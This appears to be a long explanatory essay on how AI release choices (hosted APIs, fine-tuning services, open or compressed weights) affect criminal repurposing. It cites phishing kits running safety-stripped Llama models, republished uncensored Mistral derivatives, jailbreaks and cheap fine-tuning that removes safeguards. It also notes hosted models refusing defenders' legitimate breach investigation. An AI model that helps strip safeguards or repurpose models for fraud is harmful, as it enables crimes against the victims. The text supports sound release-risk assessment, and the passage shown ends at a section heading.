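# How AI Model Release Decisions Affect the Risk of Misuse Through Repurposing

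## What repurposing is and why release decisions affect it

After training a model, an AI developer has to decide who may use it and how. The developer can keep the model on its own computers and let the public use it through a website, sell programmers access through an API, restrict it to vetted partners, or publish the whole model for anyone to download. Wider release lets more researchers and businesses study the model and build on it, but it can also make the model easier to repurpose for fraud, hacking or other harm. This trade-off became a subject of public debate in 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

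### A released model inside a fraud tool

In April 2026 a seller on a cybercrime forum began offering Bluekit, a kit for phishing, which is the use of fake messages and login pages to steal passwords. *Meet Bluekit* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes a control panel where customers can buy web domains, set up imitation login pages for services such as Gmail and Apple ID, and collect what victims enter. The panel also has an AI assistant, which by default runs a version of Llama, a family of general-purpose models that Meta publishes for download. Someone has removed this version's trained-in refusals. The menu also listed commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but these needed further set-up and Varonis could not use them in its test.

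Bluekit's AI assistant was not very good. When Varonis asked it for a complete phishing campaign against a company's head of security, it produced an outline with text that still needed editing and placeholders for the links and QR code. The rest of the kit grew from about 40 website templates in April to 176 variants imitating 97 brands in September, according to Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026). But this growth isn't evidence that the language model improved, and much of Bluekit's value to a criminal probably has little to do with AI.

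Varonis did not identify who had stripped the Llama model or how it reached the seller. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) traced those steps for a model from the French company Mistral. A commercial AI service paid an outside developer to make a version that would seldom refuse a request. Other people then republished that version 73 times on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, in compressed forms that run on ordinary computers. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 77 projects use either this model or the connection the service sells. Many are chatbots or coding assistants with no obvious criminal purpose, but at least one is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot that became known in 2023 as a tool for criminals.

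The company that trained the model, the developer who altered it, the people who repackaged it and the person who built the criminal tool were all different parties, and they did not need to plan anything together. In the wider set of models that Garcia and colleagues studied, they saw no explicit coordination between those who strip models and those who repackage them.

### What counts as repurposing

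Repurposing means putting a released model to a harmful use its developer did not intend, by modifying the model, building it into an application or combining it with other tools. Bluekit's assistant involves all three methods.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run them. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, which adapts a model to a task or changes how it behaves. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, so a programmer can use a model that stays on its owner's computers. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use. The developer can train safeguards into the model, and a host can run others around it, such as a filter that checks each request.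 A derivative is a modified, compressed or repackaged copy of a released model.

Repurposing differs from asking a safeguarded model for harmful help because it changes the model itself. If a public chatbot refuses to write a scam email, the user may try jailbreaking, which means writing prompts designed to get past the safeguards. But the safeguards remain in place for the next request, and the host can watch for the trick and fix the weakness. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model does the work once, and everyone who receives the copy can use it without repeating that work. In Hackread's *New Bluekit Phishing Kit Targets Major Platforms*, Varonis researcher Daniel Kelley said stripped open-weight models are attractive because they are "more consistent than working around prompt-level filters."

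Jailbreaking and repurposing overlap. A criminal who finds a working jailbreak, wraps it in an application and sells subscriptions has repurposed the model, even though its weights never changed. But repurposing doesn't always require a jailbreak. Cisco Talos, the network company's research arm, described a fraud service that uses Llama models on a commercial host to judge how much money a hijacked mailbox might yield, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to translate emails. Translating an email is innocent in itself, but the harm comes from the surrounding software, which turns each stolen mailbox into three tailored fraud plans. The sellers charge $1,500 plus $500 a month for the software.

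Criminals seem to prefer this kind of reuse to building their own models. The security company Rapid7 found that most offerings in the criminal market rest on jailbreaks, wrappers around commercial services, fine-tuned open-weight models or repackaged interfaces. Rapid7 sells protection against such criminals, so it has some interest in presenting them as a serious threat, but it also reported that free tools and stolen access to legitimate services often remain the default at the low-priced end of the market. Much of this reuse doesn't require released weights, so a developer who considers only the weights will overlook it.

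### From release condition to harm

A developer releasing a model chooses an access channel, a release format and controls on use. The access channel is the route by which a user reaches the model, such as a vetted programme, a public API, a fine-tuning service or a download. The release format is the form in which the developer supplies the model: hosted outputs, full weights, compressed weights or an add-on file. Each combination of channel, format and controls is a release condition. For example, offering a model through an API whose owner checks requests and bans abusers is one release condition, and offering the same model as a free download is another.

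A release condition affects harm through a chain of causes:

release condition → friction → opportunity → attempted misuse → harm

Friction is the total effort an actor must spend to repurpose the model under a given release condition, measured in money, time, skill, hardware and risk of detection. Opportunity is the amount of harmful repurposing that the condition makes feasible and worthwhile for the actors who might attempt it. Some of those actors will try, and some of their attempts will hurt people.

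The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on two criminal chatbots called WormGPT that show how release decisions affect a developer's ability to stop misuse. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, so its operators could host it on their own machines, where Mistral could not shut it down. The other used xAI's Grok through its API. A researcher told the site that xAI could in theory recognise the chatbot's hidden instructions and revoke its access keys, though he expected a cat-and-mouse game. Unlike the operators of the Mixtral version, those of the Grok version therefore risked detection by xAI and repeatedly having to replace lost access.

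The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them, or make users install a corrected version. Hosting sites can delete copies, which significantly hinders casual users, but a motivated person can look for a copy elsewhere.

The same release condition can also create different amounts of friction for different people. Removing a model's safeguards takes some effort, but downloading a model that someone else has already stripped takes much less. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the security expert Alan Woodward says that determined criminals could strip models themselves, but that distributing stripped models free to everyone is a different concern. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down one stripped model that its maker had advertised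 for offensive hacking, but others with similar advertising were still on the site in November. For people without technical skill, the friction of an open-weight release therefore depends partly on what other people and hosting sites do after the release.

Low friction creates little opportunity unless the model is good enough to be worth the effort, and Bluekit's assistant barely was. More recent open-weight models are more capable. Stokel-Walker reports that in a September 2026 test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known web-browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. Opportunity also depends on whether the actor already has a substitute, meaning another model or tool that does the same job adequately. If a good substitute is freely available, a new release may change little. Marginal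 risk is the usual name for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

Of the five items in the chain, the developer knows only the first, the release condition, with any certainty, because it chose that condition itself. It can estimate friction by experiment, but only for the methods and attackers it thinks to test. Opportunity consists of what many unknown people could do and would find worth doing, which nobody observes directly. Attempts and harms are partly visible.

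The security company Huntress recorded a 1,380% increase in device-code phishing, in which a victim unknowingly approves a criminal's login, between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. It linked much of the activity to subscription services that offer AI features. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that no two lures in hundreds of incidents were identical, which Huntress took as a sign that the criminals used generative AI. That inference is reasonable but unproven, and it does not identify the model. A developer could not tell from such figures whether its own release had contributed.

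With Bluekit, by contrast, researchers had the tool and knew which model family it used before they knew of any victims. SecurityWeek, citing Varonis, reported that no one had yet used the kit in a live campaign. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions hesitate to report AI-enabled fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, and that systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited. A low count of known cases may therefore reflect either little misuse or misuse that goes unnoticed or unreported.

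### GPT-2 and the move away from open or closed

OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-2, the first widely discussed case of a developer holding back a language model. GPT-2, announced on 14 February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the uses it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code, and published a smaller version that MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size.

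In May OpenAI named its approach "staged release", in which a developer publishes a family of models gradually, from smaller to larger, so that people have time to study each one before the next appears. That month it released a version about a quarter of the full size to the public and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. It released a half-size version in August and said that it planned to publish the full model within months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the half-size version could change the plan. Neither changed it, and OpenAI released the full weights on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported, 264 days after the announcement.

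The evidence behind that last step was mixed. When partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the half-size one scored 6.72. The small gap made OpenAI more willing to go ahead. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse so far, but it conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

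Staged release works as a safety measure only if problems at one stage become visible before the next. OpenAI found no clear sign of misuse during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. This was equally consistent with hardly anyone wanting to misuse a model that still wandered off topic, and with people misusing it without leaving a trace OpenAI could find. The first explanation seems likelier for a model that weak, but the lack of evidence alone could not settle the question, and OpenAI seems to have understood this early on. In May, it weighed factors including the ease of using each model, the likelihood that others would soon replicate it, and "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses," an early description of the attempt to estimate opportunity.

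GPT-2's release was partly open, since for months partners had access to the larger versions while the public had only the smaller ones. The researcher Toby Shevlane developed a broader idea of partial access called structured access, in which the developer keeps control of the model and outsiders use it through an interface that limits what they can do. Developers could therefore serve many users and still monitor, restrict or withdraw access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, cite structured access as an academic idea that later shaped research and policy debate.

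Writers on the subject now usually describe release as a gradient. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code anyone may use without restriction. This is clearly better than a simple choice between open and closed, but a single scale also has faults. Kembery and colleagues object that it suggests risks and benefits rise in even steps from one end to the other, and do so in the same way for every kind of use. The levels also aren't fully separate, since a user with access to one part of a model can sometimes extract information about another part. Kembery and colleagues prefer to ask which groups get which kind of access to which parts of the model. This is harder to show in a diagram but closer to the decision a developer actually makes.

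A developer can describe each release condition it is considering and pay people to find out how much effort and money repurposing the model would take under each. After release, it can track proxies for what it cannot observe, such as download counts, but it cannot count the people who would find repurposing worthwhile. Anyone who makes or judges a release decision therefore has to know whether measures of friction and opportunity can guide the choice when opportunity itself cannot be observed directly. The answer matters most for open weights, because the developer cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing the model.

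## What each access channel and release format lets a user do

A release review starts with a written list of precisely described release options. Labels such as "open" and "API" are too vague, because an API may or may not let customers fine-tune the model, and an open model may run on a laptop or need a rack of servers. Both differences change how much someone has to spend to repurpose the model.

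### Six access channels

A developer can keep a model for internal use, give access to vetted partners, offer a public API, add a fine-tuning service, let approved applicants download the weights, or let anyone download them.

| Access channel | What a user can change | What the developer can see and limit | What the developer can patch or revoke | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff can change anything | All use, if it keeps logs | Everything | None, unless someone steals the weights |
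| Vetted access | Prompts and surrounding software; also the weights, if partners receive them | Each partner's identity, and its use of a hosted model | Hosted access, but not a copy already handed over | Any copy a partner keeps or leaks |
| Public API | Prompts and surrounding software | Accounts, requests, outputs and volume | The model, the filters and each account | Outputs already delivered |
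| Hosted fine-tuning | The model's behaviour, through training data | Accounts, requests, outputs, training data and the altered model | The original model, the altered model and each account | Outputs already delivered |
| Gated download | The weights and every safeguard | Who applied and what they declared | Future downloads only | Control of every copy already downloaded |
| Open download | The weights and every safeguard | Download counts and whatever users publish | Its own download page only | Control of every copy already downloaded |

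Internal use gives a developer the most control, because outsiders can repurpose the model only if they steal it. It can still harm people outside the company. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts how OpenAI traced a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mainly to an unreleased research model, which was running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test. Nobody had repurposed that model, so the incident is weak evidence about misuse, but a review that scores internal use as risk-free would be wrong.

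Several programmes in 2026 are based on vetted access, which can mean either an account on a hosted model or a copy of the weights. The developer can close an account but can't take back a copy. According to *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), Meta offered its first LLaMA model case by case to academics, government bodies and industry laboratories in February 2023, and the weights leaked online a week after it began taking requests.

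On a public API, the user controls only the prompts and the software around them. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), the developer can monitor requests, limit their rate, check users' identities and block anyone at any time. These controls work badly when the developer can't tell a harmful request from an ordinary one, as with the fraud service that used GPT-4o-mini for translation, or when criminals use stolen access keys. Hosted safeguards can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, commercial models refused its requests because the material included real attack commands, so its team finished the work on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often this happens.

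Even with API access, a developer can't take back the outputs users receive. Someone who collects enough of them can train another model to imitate the first. Commey lists this process, called distillation, among the ways to obtain a substitute for the original model.

Hosted fine-tuning lets a customer alter the model without holding its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the developer's computers use them to train a private version, which the customer then queries. Solaiman and colleagues note that this training can override a model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm. The developer still has much more control than it would after a download, because the training data and the altered model stay on its machines. It can screen the data, test the altered model and delete it. The description should record whether the developer plans to do these things.

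With a gated download, the developer checks people when they request the model. Depending on how strict the gate is, the developer may learn who they are, make them accept terms of use and refuse them later versions. But it doesn't learn what they do with the model on their own computers. Brammer thinks gating probably prevents little misuse, partly because gated models leak. An open download doesn't have even this initial check.

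Licences don't make up for this. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, under a licence that lets anyone copy, modify, fine-tune and sell it. Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to language models and take in more than $20 million in any twelve months, and it requires a visible credit in very large products. Neither condition would deter someone building a phishing kit, nor would the licence's requirement that users obey the law, since phishing is already illegal.

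### Release formats and the memory they need

A developer can supply the same model as full-precision weights, compressed weights or a package that runs with one command, and can supply changes to it as a small adapter file. Full-precision and compressed weights differ mainly in how much memory they take up. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer normally has to hold all of its weights in memory. Large models usually run on GPUs (graphics processing units), whose built-in memory is expensive. The size of the weights follows from one line of arithmetic:

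memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Full-precision weights today usually take 16 bits each. Quantisation compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values, so it needs fewer bits. One popular compressed format averages about 4.85 bits per weight, because it keeps some weights at higher precision and stores scaling factors alongside the rest.

At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters needs 3 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 billion bytes, or 6 GB. At 4.85 bits, it needs 1.8 GB. Running the model takes extra memory, mostly to keep track of the text it is working on. As a rule of thumb, Solaiman and colleagues put this extra memory at around 20%.

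| Parameters | Bits per weight | Weights alone | With 20% added | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16 | 6 GB | 7.2 GB | A desktop graphics card |
| 3 billion | 4.85 | 1.8 GB | 2.2 GB | A Raspberry Pi 5 |
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 168 GB | Three 80 GB server GPUs |
| 70 billion | 4.85 | 42.4 GB | 50.9 GB | One 80 GB server GPU, or a high-memory desktop |

The smaller model's figures match results in practice. *Offline AI Modules* (Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami, 2026) reports tests of models of roughly this size on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. It found that a 3-billion-parameter model rarely runs at a usable speed at 16 bits, but the compressed version, at about 1.9 GB, is quick enough for conversation.

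The 70-billion-parameter model no longer needs a server once it is compressed. The three 80 GB GPUs for the uncompressed model would have cost about $75,000 at the prices Solaiman and colleagues gave in early 2025. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) includes speed measurements for a 63 GB model file on a Mac Studio, an Apple desktop computer, so the compressed 42 GB file should fit comfortably. It might run slowly, because many 70-billion-parameter models use all their parameters for each token, or short piece of text, while the model in that test uses only about 5 billion.

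Compression reduces a model's quality, but perhaps not by much. When Afariogun and colleagues had their models sort 400 news items by topic in five languages, the models stayed about as accurate at 4.85 bits, although they became up to 6.4% worse on a measure of how well they predict text. Sorting news is an easy task, so the result doesn't show whether a compressed model would keep its ability to do something harder, such as finding flaws in software.

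Compressing a model also doesn't require the hardware needed to run the original. *GPTQ* (2022) introduced a method that loads a few layers at a time, and used it to compress models of 175 billion parameters on a single 80 GB GPU. A model of that size takes up 350 GB at 16 bits.

OpenAI itself compressed the two gpt-oss open-weight models before releasing them in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model runs on a single 80 GB GPU and the smaller one needs only 16 GB of memory. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the smaller model 20.9 billion parameters and a file size of 12.8 GiB (13.7 GB). Most of its weights take 4.25 bits each. If they all took 16 bits, the model would be 41.8 GB, which matches the measurement in *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025). OpenAI's choice of format therefore made the model small enough for a good gaming PC.

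An adapter is a small file of changes that works only with the original weights. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, training leaves the original weights alone and learns two thin grids of numbers for each large grid it adjusts. For a grid of 8,192 by 8,192, which holds 67 million weights, the two thin grids might each be 8,192 by 16 and together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Making an adapter also takes far less memory than full fine-tuning, which for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 3.25 TB, four times the size of its 16-bit weights. If anyone can download the base model, publishing an adapter has much the same effect as publishing the whole altered model, but the file is far easier to share.

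One-command packages reduce the skill needed to run a model, but not the memory. *gpt-oss-20b*, a page from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, gives a single command that starts the model on any graphics card with at least 16 GB of memory. This removes most of the technical work and so probably widens adoption. Moonshot AI's download page also offers one-line commands for Kimi K3, but they only help users who have a very large server.

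### What an open release makes permanent

Commey counts the inability to recall downloaded weights as a separate loss from the ordinary misuse that builds up each month. His illustrative model sets this loss at zero for hosted access and above zero for open weights, but he also tests cases where hosting carries permanent losses, such as after a break-in at the provider. Separating the two is useful in a review because people then have to consider what they would want to undo later.

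A developer might want to respond to something it learns about the model. Brammer's working group concluded that outsiders make most discoveries of abilities the developer hadn't foreseen. If the model is hosted, the developer can add a filter or withdraw access. Once users have downloaded the model, the developer can only warn people.

The hardware a model needs can also change after release, as it did with Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 TB, even though Moonshot had compressed most of the weights to about 4 bits each. Moonshot recommended 64 or more AI chips to run the model efficiently. Commey cites this as a case where "downloadable" and "usable" are far apart, and for most people they are. But the weights would fit in the memory of twelve NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which hold 141 GB each.

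Others then lowered the requirement further. NVIDIA (2026) published its own compressed version 18 days after the weights came out. QuantTrio's copy, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, stores most weights in 2.5 bits each and runs on one server with eight H200s. The formula gives 875 GB for its weights, and the eight GPUs hold 1,128 GB. The GPUs would cost about $256,000 at early 2025 prices, which is still more than a hobbyist would likely spend, although people can rent such servers. Because others can compress a model after its release, the developer doesn't control whether the model's size keeps casual users away.

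A developer can move from hosted access to open weights, but not back. This is a good reason to start with hosting, provided the developer uses the time to learn something that could affect its decision to release the weights. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. In the launch post, published under its product brand (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot had already promised the weights by that date and said it was working out technical details with partners. The post mentioned no finding that would stop the release. OpenAI had at least said in 2019 that misuse of the half-size GPT-2 could change its plans.

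### Comparing options by ease of use and by level of access

*Beyond Release* observes that making a model available doesn't make it usable. Solaiman and colleagues divide access into three axes. Resourcing is whether people can afford the hardware, storage and running costs. Technical usability is whether they have the skill and the software, including a convenient interface. Utility is whether the model does what they need, such as working in their language or handling images. The paper applies these axes to two open-weight and two closed models that ranked near the top of a Stanford leaderboard in early 2025.

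| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek v3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| GPUs needed to host it | 12 H100s | 8 H200s | Outsiders cannot host it | Outsiders cannot host it |
| API price per million tokens, input / output | $5 / $16 | $0.27 / $1.10 | $10 / $30 | $3 / $15 |
| Who offers an API | Third parties | Developer and third parties | Developer and third parties | Developer and third parties |
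| Fine-tuning possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts images | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Longest input, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 200,000 |

All four models also had a chat page, so someone without a server could use any of them. Claude's API was slightly cheaper than Llama's. For users without a server, whether the weights were open or closed hardly affected ease of use. The difference mattered to users who could pay for the GPUs, and no developer could monitor those users. Llama's API traffic went to third-party hosts, so they, rather than Meta, could monitor it.

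The prices and models are now out of date, but the axes still work as a checklist. They don't rank the options, because Solaiman and colleagues list each item's benefits and risks without weighing them. The hardware figures are also worth checking against the formula, because the paper gives DeepSeek v3's size as about 1.3 TB, which wouldn't fit on the eight H200s it recommends. That is the size of the 671-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. At the recommended 8 bits, it takes about 671 GB.

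Brammer's report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, divides access into seven levels by how much of the model outsiders can reach, and rates the risk of malicious use at each. It rates the risk as low at level 0, where the model is fully closed, and at level 1, where the developer publishes a paper. The rating is low-medium at level 2, where an API returns only outputs, and medium at level 3, where a research API also exposes some of the model's components. Levels 4 and 5, which are gated and ungated downloads, are both rated medium-high. Level 6, where the developer publishes everything, is rated high.

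These ratings come from interviews, a survey and six months of working-group discussions, so they reflect informed opinion rather than measured misuse. The order seems broadly right, but the gradient has no place for hosted fine-tuning. Its description of level 3 assumes that the developer prevents fine-tuning, yet customers could fine-tune both closed models in Solaiman and colleagues' comparison. The evidence for the top rating also looks weak. Brammer cites a study in which researchers removed a Llama 2 model's safety training for under $200, but this required the weights, which some gated releases also provide. The study is therefore poor evidence for rating level 6 above levels 4 and 5.

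The ratings also leave out how capable the model is, which affects opportunity. The gradient helps a reviewer notice what each option gives users, but the reviewer still has to describe the particular model.

### One release option written out

The table below describes gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, as OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025. It covers two release conditions, downloadable weights and hosted access, because OpenAI also arranged for companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to host the model. A host can filter requests and ban customers, but anyone it turns away can download the same weights.

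| Item | Description |
|---|---|
| Model | gpt-oss-20b, a text model with 20.9 billion parameters |
| Access channel | Open download from Hugging Face; also hosted by outside companies |
| Release format | Compressed weights, mostly at 4.25 bits, in a 12.8 GiB file; one-command packages available |
| Hardware needed | 16 GB of memory, as on a gaming graphics card |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, which permits modification and commercial use |
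| What a user can change | The weights, the trained-in safeguards, the instructions and all surrounding software |
| What OpenAI can see | Download counts and altered copies that people publish, but no local use; hosts can see their own customers' requests |
| What OpenAI can limit | Nothing on a user's own machine |
| What OpenAI can patch | It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it |
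| What OpenAI can revoke | Its own download page |
| Permanent loss | Control of every downloaded copy and everything people make from it |
| What others may change later | Smaller compressed copies, adapters and versions without safeguards |
| Safety evidence before release | OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high capability |
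| Still to find out | Who would want to repurpose this model, what they could use instead, and how much effort it would take them |

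## Who might repurpose the model and what they could use instead

Everyone who downloads gpt-oss-20b gets the same 12.8 GiB file, but repurposing the model for harm is much harder for people with less technical skill. Someone who trains models for a living would probably find it routine to remove the safeguards OpenAI trained into it, while someone who has only used a chat website couldn't do it.

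A release condition therefore creates different amounts of friction for different actors. The same step can stop an opportunistic actor, who misuses a model only if doing so is cheap and easy, and barely slow a sophisticated actor, who has the means to overcome restrictions or get a comparable model elsewhere. A reviewer who writes "moderate friction" next to a release option has probably averaged the effects on these two groups. It also isn't always obvious whom a step will stop. Identity checks on an API, for example, may not stop amateurs, because Rapid7 found that stolen access is already common at the cheap end of the criminal market.

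### A taxonomy of threat actors

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) provides a more detailed way to describe the people a release might help. The taxonomy, which began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, has six attributes with a total of 29 tiers.

| Attribute | Tiers, from least to most capable |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Uses existing interfaces; runs their own copy of a model; builds tools around models; changes the weights; makes breakthroughs |
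| Prior domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts; can plan an approach; can carry it out alone; has complete mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people who do everything; a small group with an informal leader; a group with defined roles; an organisation with central command; an institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted resources, such as a university laboratory; their own purpose-built facilities; large-scale facilities |
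| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time horizon | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent in the past. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell in the bottom two tiers, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Most of the European plotters could have afforded a gaming PC for gpt-oss-20b, but not the GPUs for even a heavily compressed Kimi K3.

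To fill in the taxonomy, a reviewer picks one adversary, chooses a tier or range of tiers for every attribute, and writes the profile down before anyone tests the model. Zhang compares this to medical researchers registering their analysis plan before a trial. The testers should then write only prompts if that is all the adversary can do, and fine-tune the model if the adversary can change its weights. The adversary's money and time set the testers' budget and deadline.

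Zhang describes two profiles. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone for several months with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000. This person already has much of the scientific knowledge, so the test should focus on whether the model helps with planning. The other is a group of five criminals with up to $1 million who want a quick payoff. They know little about their targets, so the test should focus on whether the model can supply that knowledge.

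The profiles also show how easily reviewers could disagree about tiers. Zhang gives the microbiologist minimal experience of AI beyond consumer chat interfaces, which matches the lowest technical tier, but places them one tier higher, with people who can run their own copy of a model. For an open-weight release, this choice determines whether the microbiologist is counted as able to use the download without help. Zhang reports no test of whether independent reviewers would assign the same tiers.

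The taxonomy covers what an actor can do, but not how badly they want to do it or how much risk of arrest they will accept, so a reviewer can't use it to tell who is opportunistic. The reviewer also has to guess how many people fit each profile. In bioterrorism, at least, most seem to be unskilled. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that the median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. Zhang designed the tiers for hacking and weapons of mass destruction, so they may fit fraud less well.

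Even so, a completed profile would improve on most published safety policies. In April 2026, Zhang surveyed the policies of twelve developers. The start-up Magic described an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no particular actor. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing of the kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

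### Marginal risk, with phishing as an example

A profile doesn't show what the actor would do if the developer didn't release the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. Here is how they apply to a developer that is considering an open release of a new text model and worries about phishing.

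| Step | Applied to phishing |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including the actors and their resources | A small criminal group uses the model to write emails tailored to each victim |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Criminals already use templates, older models and kits such as Bluekit |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Email providers and operating systems filter suspicious messages |
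| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | In a simulation, compare the new model with the best free alternative on cost and on how many people the emails fool |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders could respond | Providers can update their filters and use models to detect phishing |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | The estimate assumes that filters catch AI-written messages as well as human ones, and that the model only writes text and doesn't run the campaign |

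For ordinary phishing emails, a new text model probably adds little. The sellers of the Bluekit phishing kit already had a Llama model with its safeguards removed, and the model's weak drafts don't seem to have held the kit back. Kapoor and colleagues expected filters to deal with phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. That is less certain, because Huntress later found hundreds of lures with no two alike, which would defeat any filter that looks for known wording.

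Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk. One of these four, Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person), also left out existing defences and its own uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues say these studies can't show on their own that open models have increased the risk, though they don't call the studies wrong.

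Using this framework, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused documented harm. They rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the tools.

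That was in February 2024, and open models have since become much better at hacking. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Exploiting a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but a developer would be wrong to rely on the 2024 rating today.

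Later studies have measured more of what Kapoor and colleagues asked for. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only web search. The trial measured how much models help beyond web search. Measuring how much one more release adds would require giving the comparison group the best models already available.

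OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models before releasing it. On a test of practical biology knowledge, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of one of OpenAI's best closed models, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability. Zhang objects that studies like these assume different actors, so their estimates of added risk use different baselines.

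### The "Open-Weight Paradox"

People can fine-tune away a model's safeguards even when they can only reach it through an API, if the API offers fine-tuning. In 2024, Qi and colleagues did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold to customers. The risk of such fine-tuning is the main argument for restricting weights, and developers often treat an API as the safe alternative to an open release. Gomes (2026) disputes that view in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, concluding that restricting downloads closes off one route but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Gomes warns that restriction may even make things worse by driving users to informal tools and foreign providers that nobody supervises, and would rather build controls into the chips that run the models.

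A company that hosts a model can act against misuse. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, closed developers can monitor use, ban customers, improve safeguards and withdraw a model.

This reply seems mostly right. The GPT-3.5 experiment showed that a customer could alter a hosted model cheaply, but not that a criminal could keep using the altered model for months without OpenAI noticing. The model also never left OpenAI's computers, so nobody could republish it the way others republished the stripped Mistral model. A host can also decline to offer fine-tuning, which removes this route.

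But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safer. They point out that a model's host may struggle to tell a criminal looking for software flaws from a security researcher doing the same.

Gomes's evidence that restriction displaces misuse is weaker. It includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. People clearly get around restrictions, but neither example involves criminals switching from hosted models to open ones. Gomes's argument is also about restriction "without governed alternatives", and an affordable, monitored API is arguably one. The paper gives developers good reason to assess hosted fine-tuning as a separate release condition, but not to treat it as equivalent to a download.

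### How long a substitute is missing

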